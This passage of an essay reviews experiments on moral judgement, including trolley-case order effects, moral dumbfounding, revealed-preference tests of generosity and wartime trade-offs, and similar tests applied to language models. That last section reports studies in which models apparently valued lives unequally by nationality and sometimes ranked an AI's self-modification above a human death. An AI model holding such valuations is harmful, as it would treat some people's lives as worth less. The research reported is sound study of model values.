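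On a website, 332 volunteers rated 30 stories on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. In 17 of the 18 pairs of stories, the ratings differed clearly in the expected direction. Volunteers thought it worse to act than to let something happen, worse to harm someone as a means, and worse to harm someone by touching them. The researchers then showed volunteers pairs they had rated differently in this way and asked them to explain the difference.

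| Share of justifications | Act or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason that fitted the person's verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that there was any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |

Some people may have rated two stories differently by accident and so had nothing to justify, but the gaps remained when the researchers controlled for the size of the rating differences. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) examined the doctrine of double effect in another large web sample.

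The 32% is good evidence that most people don't consciously derive their verdicts from the doctrine of double effect. They might still derive them unconsciously, as speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't write down. Yudkowsky's moral function was supposed to work like this. The 81% is weaker evidence for conscious derivation, because someone who sees two stories side by side can spot the difference between them even if she didn't rely on it when she judged them. As Cushman and colleagues say, their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

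The results for physical contact are different again. People could often identify the principle, but some then rejected it. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, "but that view is hard to justify now". So a principle can fit a person's verdicts even if she would not accept it as a premise.

### Julie and Mark

A better-known study seems to show that people have no reasons for some of their moral views. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, with contraception, while travelling abroad. In the story, nobody was harmed. According to Stanley (2019), people condemned the siblings and cited harms such as psychological distress, and most still insisted that the act was wrong after the experimenter pointed out that these harms did not occur in the story. Psychologists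 call this "moral dumbfounding".

Cushman and colleagues observe that the principle behind this verdict may be as simple as "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex", which everyone in the study could state. People couldn't justify the principle, but every derivation starts from premises it doesn't prove, and we don't usually say that someone who can't explain why happiness is good has no reason to help others. Dumbfounding is therefore compatible with moral reasoning being derivation, though it suggests that people run out of justifications much sooner than they expect.

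People may also have had reasons that the experimenter refused to count. Readers may not believe a story's claim that nobody was harmed. They may also condemn the siblings for taking a risk, as they would condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) re-examined the case with such doubts in mind in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. According to the figures quoted in *Moral Dumbfounding*, only 14 of their participants had no supporting reason. Three of the 14 disapproved of the siblings, and only one of those, or 1.9% of the whole sample, persisted in disapproving. The original study was never published, so this failure to reproduce its result is important evidence.

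### Which case comes first

Philosophers can state the doctrine of double effect, so their verdicts might be steadier than other people's. Some philosophers had used this idea to defend their reliance on intuitions. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that until the early 2010s, nearly all the experiments that cast doubt on intuitions had tested people without philosophical training.

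A philosopher and a psychologist, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, put this defence to the test. They asked people about two ways of saving five lives. In Switch, a bystander diverts a trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, the bystander shoves a heavy person in front of it. Half the participants read Switch first and half read Push first. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many rated the two acts as equally good or bad:

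| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read Push first usually condemn it, and many then condemn Switch too. People who read Switch first often approve of it but don't go on to approve of Push. The first group seems to be trying to treat similar cases alike, as Hare said anyone who uses "ought" must. So the effect of order, which Dai suspected in moral argument generally, may come partly from people trying to be consistent.

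Order also seemed to change which principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using a death as a means is better than, worse than or the same as causing one as a side effect. According to Schwitzgebel (2012), 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The questionnaire also included a pair of cases about luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. When the order of both pairs favoured treating the cases differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when the order of both favoured treating them alike.

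Schwitzgebel thinks many of the philosophers chose a principle to fit verdicts they had already given. One of his readers objected that ethics ought to work this way, with us judging the cases first and then looking for the principle that underlies our judgements. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way could well be true. But if the order of two stories can change whether someone accepts the principle, her verdicts didn't come from a steady commitment to it.

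In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried several ways to reduce the order effect. The participants included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to think about arguments on both sides and about different versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order influenced them just as much. Of all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 45% did when Switch came second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected, and neither were specialists in ethics.

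This time, order made no clear difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% with Switch first, 62% with Switch second). This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the new questionnaire left out the cases about luck and only 66 of the philosophers were in conditions close to those of the first study. But there is now much stronger evidence that order changes verdicts than that it changes principles.

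### When a verdict contradicts a principle

Suppose someone believes that we should always do whatever saves the most lives, then meets a case in which doing so seems wrong. Logic doesn't determine whether she should give up the principle or her judgment about the case. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel studied this choice in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). Their participants strongly endorsed such a utilitarian principle, then read a dilemma in which the great majority thought that following it would be wrong. Afterwards they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours.

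This is a reasonable response from someone who trusts the verdict more than the principle. But one counterexample makes a universal principle false, so if people only agree with it less, they may have understood it as a rule with exceptions from the start.

Hard cases don't always have this effect. In one experiment in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, some people considered a moral belief as a simple claim, while others considered it as a decision in a complicated situation. The second group reported that their attitudes had changed more, but both groups made similar judgements about whether the belief was right and whether it applied universally. People may overestimate how much a difficult example has changed their views.

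Moral preferences can also change without any counterexample. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) describes two experiments in which people learned new moral rules by making decisions and finding out whether the experimenters counted each decision as correct. Their preferences shifted towards the new rules when those rules led to utilitarian choices. People can learn what a rule requires from this feedback, but it gives them no reason to think the rule is good.

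### Intuitions as premises

The fact that people's verdicts can depend on the order of two stories doesn't rule out that moral conclusions follow from premises, just as mistakes in adding up a bill don't refute arithmetic. But someone who doubts a sum can count the coins, while moral philosophers often check a principle against their verdicts on particular cases, and the experiments found those verdicts to be unsteady. If a person would approve of Switch on its own but condemn it after reading Push, she has to decide which verdict to trust before she can use either as a premise.

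Critics have answered that the order of two stories is unlikely to matter outside the laboratory unless its influence lasts. Schwitzgebel (2015) replies that he never claimed that it lasts. He worries that a philosopher's opinion may shift one way on one occasion and the other way on the next. That seems a fair worry about a judgement someone makes once and then builds on, but less so about one she has reconsidered from many angles over many years.

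Another response is to start from general principles instead of cases. Lerner (2013) discusses philosophers who think that some moral principles are self-evident, and that we may reject a verdict about a particular case if it conflicts with one. The order of the stories then wouldn't affect a derivation, as long as it didn't affect the principles themselves. The 2012 results suggest that it might, and the 2015 results don't settle the question.

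We could also rely on the verdicts that change least when the order of the cases changes. In the larger study, where 7 meant extremely bad, the average rating of Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, while Switch went from 3.2 to 4.2. Push therefore looks like the safer premise, but people apparently condemn it so firmly partly because of the physical contact. In the same study, people gave an average rating of 4.5 to a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, compared with 5.3 for Push. Some people in the 2006 study, once they had noticed the physical contact, decided that it made no moral difference.

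## Experiments on whether moral choices fit a utility function

Someone whose verdict on Switch depends on whether she has just read Push doesn't have one fixed ranking of the two acts, but her choices as a whole might still fit a utility function much better than random choices would. Economists can test this with a method they developed to study what people buy at different prices. Researchers have since applied it to choices about gifts and killing in wartime, and to the answers of AI language models.

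### Two rounds with forty tokens

The test needs several choices, each from a different budget. Suppose you divide 40 tokens between yourself and a stranger. In the first round, a token is worth 3 points to you if you keep it and 1 point to the stranger if you give it away. In the second round, it is worth 1 point to you and 3 to the stranger. Fay and Gus choose as follows:

| | First round | Second round |
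|---|---|---|
| Fay | Keeps 30 tokens: 90 points for her, 10 for the stranger | Keeps 35 tokens: 35 points for her, 15 for the stranger |
| Gus | Keeps 5 tokens: 15 points for him, 35 for the stranger | Keeps 35 tokens: 35 points for him, 15 for the stranger |

Assume that each of them likes an outcome better if it gives both people more. Gus then contradicts himself:

1. In the first round he could have kept 24 tokens, for 72 points and 16. That is more for both people than 35 and 15. He chose 15 and 35 instead, so he must prefer 15 and 35 to 35 and 15.
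2. In the second round he could have kept 28 tokens, for 28 points and 36. That is more for both people than 15 and 35. He chose 35 and 15 instead, so he must prefer 35 and 15 to 15 and 35.

No utility function can give each of two outcomes a higher number than the other. Fay's first choice shows in the same way that she prefers 90 and 10 to 35 and 15. Her second choice doesn't show the reverse, because she couldn't have got 90 points in that round. A utility function can therefore fit both her choices.

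A contradiction can also run through a longer chain, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such cycles. If a chain of choices shows A to be at least as good as B, the person must never pick B when she could have had A with part of her budget left over. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them all. This is a representation theorem for a short list of observed choices. It doesn't cover attitudes to risk, and because everyone must choose in every round, the test can't detect options a person is unable to rank.

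### Gifts of money

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether generosity is consistent in this sense. Their 176 participants, volunteers from economics courses, divided tokens with an anonymous fellow participant in eight or eleven rounds, including the two above. Each point was worth ten cents. The experimenters picked one round at random and paid out the participant's choice, so being generous cost participants real money.

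Eighteen people violated GARP. For fourteen of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction, and only three were seriously inconsistent by the researchers' threshold. Budgets that made violations unlikely would have been a weak test of consistency, so Andreoni and Miller also simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. About 78% of them violated the axioms when given eight rounds, and 95% when given eleven. Simulated people who copied a randomly picked participant's choice in each round violated them only slightly less often.

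The consistent participants didn't share a morality. If s is the number of points for oneself and o the number for the other person, three simple utility functions fit 76 of the 176 people exactly:

| Behaviour | Utility function | People |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | s | 40 |
| Gives both people the same number of points | The smaller of s and o | 25 |
| Gives each token to whoever gets more points from it | s + o | 11 |

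The second function depends only on how the worse-off person fares, and the third is utilitarian. Most of the other participants made choices that roughly fit one of the three.

In the last session, some participants also broke the assumption that more for both is better. The experimenters fixed an unequal division of points and asked how many cents each point should be worth, from 0 to 10. About 23% of participants sometimes chose to lower everyone's payment, apparently because they disliked being so far behind. Their choices could still fit a utility function that also counts the gap between the two people's points.

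### Lives in a war

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 American adults a moral dilemma about war. Country A is certain to win its war against country B. If it fights only B's army, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and the soldiers will live. Country A can also kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

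Participants said what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios that varied the numbers at risk and the exchange rate between soldiers and civilians. They went through all 21 twice. In the baseline version, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other version, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war.

Most people (71%) chose a compromise at least once. These are the shares who never violated GARP:

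| Version | Everyone | People who made compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Civilians supported the war | 77% | 64% |
| Soldiers had volunteered | 78% | 58% |

Only about 1% of simulated random responders did this, and in the baseline version half of them made at least 61 violations. The right-hand column is the better evidence, because someone who spares every civilian in every scenario can't make inconsistent choices.

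Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a function to the average answers. With one parameter rounded to 2, it is:

Rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, and α is the weight on civilians. In the baseline version α was 0.61, which gives these scores for the example:

| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Rightness |
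|---|---|---|
| 4 million | None | 1.56 |
| 2 million | 3 million | 2.19 |
| None | 6 million | 1.53 |

The compromise has the highest utility because a square root grows more slowly as the number of lives saved increases, so the first lives saved in each group add the most utility. Someone who only wanted to maximize the number of survivors would bomb the cities.

The weight on civilians fell to 0.49 when they had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. No single function of the number of survivors can fit all three versions. We could keep one function by counting a volunteer's death and a conscript's death as different outcomes, as the reluctant mountaineer did with staying at home. Guzmán and colleagues think that the mind unconsciously builds a temporary function for each situation. They argue that people would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons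 to avoid contradictions by conscious reasoning.

In the psychologist Joshua Greene's rival theory, an emotional alarm against doing harm competes with deliberate cost-benefit reasoning. Greene replied that this theory allows for compromises too. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that his theory can't explain why the compromises are so consistent.

That conclusion seems premature, because a very simple rule can produce consistent compromises. Suppose someone always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. Rounding aside, her choices maximise the number of civilians spared times the number of soldiers saved, so she never violates GARP, and she doesn't need to remember her earlier answers. People's average answers changed with the exchange rate, so not everyone can have been following this rule. But the pass rates alone don't show that anyone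 was weighing one group's lives against the other's.

### Things people say they would never trade

When asked, many people say that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an ancient forest. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such answers in *Protected Values* (1997), their term for values that people resist trading for anything else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanging a sacred value for something like money a "taboo trade-off". He and his colleagues found that people could be outraged at someone merely for considering one.

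Participants can refuse to trade and still pass the GARP test. A participant who spares every civilian at any cost makes choices that fit the utility function c. Someone who gave civilians lexical priority over soldiers would make exactly the same choices. Debreu's theorem is about whole rankings, and some utility function will still fit any 21 choices that person makes. The high pass rates therefore don't show how many people have values they won't trade.

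Baron and Spranca propose that protected values are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. A rule against felling ancient forests forbids me to fell one without requiring me to spend my life stopping other people. It also implies that felling one forest may be as wrong as felling ten. This explains protected values better than lexical priority would. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, a person who refuses every price acts as if the value had infinite utility, and it isn't clear that this idea is coherent. If forests had infinite utility for her, she would do nothing but protect them.

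Or people may be unable to compare forests with money, which would leave a gap in their preferences like the one between the egg and the album. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* explains that nobody can draw an indifference curve, a line joining combinations of goods that a person likes equally, for a protected value. This is true on either explanation, so to tell them apart we could ask the same person whether she would give up an existing economic gain to bring a forest back. Lexical priority implies that she would, whereas someone with a gap might keep whatever she already had. The outrage Tetlock found also doesn't fit well with a gap, since people who can't compare two things are usually torn between them.

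A third explanation is that "never" is just how people answer this kind of question. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, asked people to think of counterexamples to their own absolute claims, and this weakened some of the claims. People also said quantity made no difference, but they refused less often when the harm was small or unlikely. When two protected values conflicted, people resolved the conflict much as they did with ordinary values, although they tended to think such conflicts don't really happen.

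The method of questioning also affects the results. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin measured preferences in two ways. With one method, people with protected values were less sensitive to quantities than other people were, as in earlier studies, but with the other method they were more sensitive.

For many people, then, "never" seems to be a strong opinion that they formed without thinking about hard cases. True lexical priority wouldn't fade as the harm became less likely. Still, Baron and Leshner say the refusals don't seem to be mere posturing. Some values may also be absolute only up to a point. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes moral obligations as thresholds, so that a designer may not let safety fall below some minimum but may trade away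 any safety above it. A person with such a threshold would refuse some exchanges and accept others without contradicting herself.

### The same test on language models

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of experiment because they can answer thousands of questions without fatigue or payment. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) tested 39 models on 161 rounds of five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to risk harming a few people to save many. In each round, a model chose one combination of answers from a list of 100. The lists worked like budgets, so a model often had to move away from its preferred answer to one question to get closer to its preferred answer to another.

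Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers facing the same lists. These were versions of Gemini 1.5, Claude 3, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen1.5 and Mixtral, all now out of date. If every model had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so the seven passes are probably not all due to chance, but they are weak evidence about any particular model. A model could pass by coming closer to satisfying GARP than 95% of the random choosers, even if it still violated GARP.

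Mazeika and colleagues used a simpler question on a larger scale. They gave 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model may choose differently when asked again, the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ, and assumed:

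Probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the number is 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers use a computer to find the averages and spreads that best match the answers, then check them against comparisons they had held back.

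The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Some of the values were unattractive, such as GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure comes from curves on which utility rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in the number of lives, so a modest difference in utility between two countries can produce a large exchange rate.

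### Forced choices, wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, spelling, option labels and phrasing of their questions, and the utilities stayed much the same. The order of the options mattered more, because some models kept answering "A" when the two outcomes swapped places. The researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, so that answering "A" both times counted as a tie. The utility functions then fitted better. They infer that a model always answers "A" to express indifference when it has to choose. That may be right, but a model that hadn't compared the outcomes at all could give the same answers.

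In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference. It gave that answer for every pair of countries, and so treated all lives as equal. When they removed the neutral option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Forcing a choice can't fully explain the ranking, because a model with no leaning would have produced ties in Mazeika and colleagues' method. Still, a leaning that disappears when the model may decline to choose is much less alarming than a settled willingness to sacrifice ten people for one.

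Models' choices also depend on the task they are doing when they choose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 outcomes. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but in news articles and Reddit posts it did so for none of them.

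A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what suits the post rather than what it prefers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a change in the model's preferences. Either way, an exchange rate measured in one context is a poor predictor of the same model's choices in another.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for a different kind of inconsistency. They rewrote each of 100 outcomes in seven versions, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of the outcome to that alternative. So as the versions improve, the model should never choose them less often. These are some of the shares of comparisons that met this condition:

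| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |

The other models were versions of GLM-4.5, Nemotron 3, Mistral and Llama 3.1. The results don't support the claim that larger models are more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. When the researchers showed models two versions of the same outcome side by side, the models nearly always picked the better one, so they could tell which was better. The condition is strict, though, because a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Choices mostly moved in the right direction.

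### From a good fit to a cause

Language models' choices fit a utility function partly because of how the models work. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, such as "A", the rule that turns its internal scores into probabilities is the same as economists' standard formula for choice with random variation, with the scores in place of utilities. Any such model, however badly trained, therefore has "utilities" for the options in a single question. Finding out whether these stay the same from one question to the next requires an experiment.

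Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its fitted utilities, and did so better in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses that information to choose. To show that, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed accordingly.

Some evidence also suggests that the fitted utilities don't motivate models outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would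 fund a particular outcome if its text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

When told to try harder, the models produced the better text in 77% of comparisons, so they had been capable of more effort. They also responded to some consequences, writing worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Equal effort doesn't rule out a preference, since a conscientious employee might work equally hard for two good causes while preferring one. But anyone who treats a fitted utility function as a model's goal has to explain why the model makes no extra effort to achieve it.

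The halfway rule raises the same difficulty for people. A utility function can summarise choices that someone made by a rule of thumb, by deriving duties from premises, or by weighing lives against each other. Predicting new choices is a harder test than fitting old ones, but the function will pass that too if the person follows the same rule each time. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), a study of consumer choices, similarly points out that even if a model's estimates of what a person wants fit one utility function perfectly, that function may not be the person's.

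Consistency doesn't make values good. The forty students who kept every token satisfied GARP perfectly, and so did those who always shared equally. If GPT-4o really did value lives by nationality, a better fit would only mean that it applied this prejudice more consistently. A reasonable person can also look inconsistent, as the polite guest choosing cake does if the experimenter doesn't know that she is trying not to be greedy.
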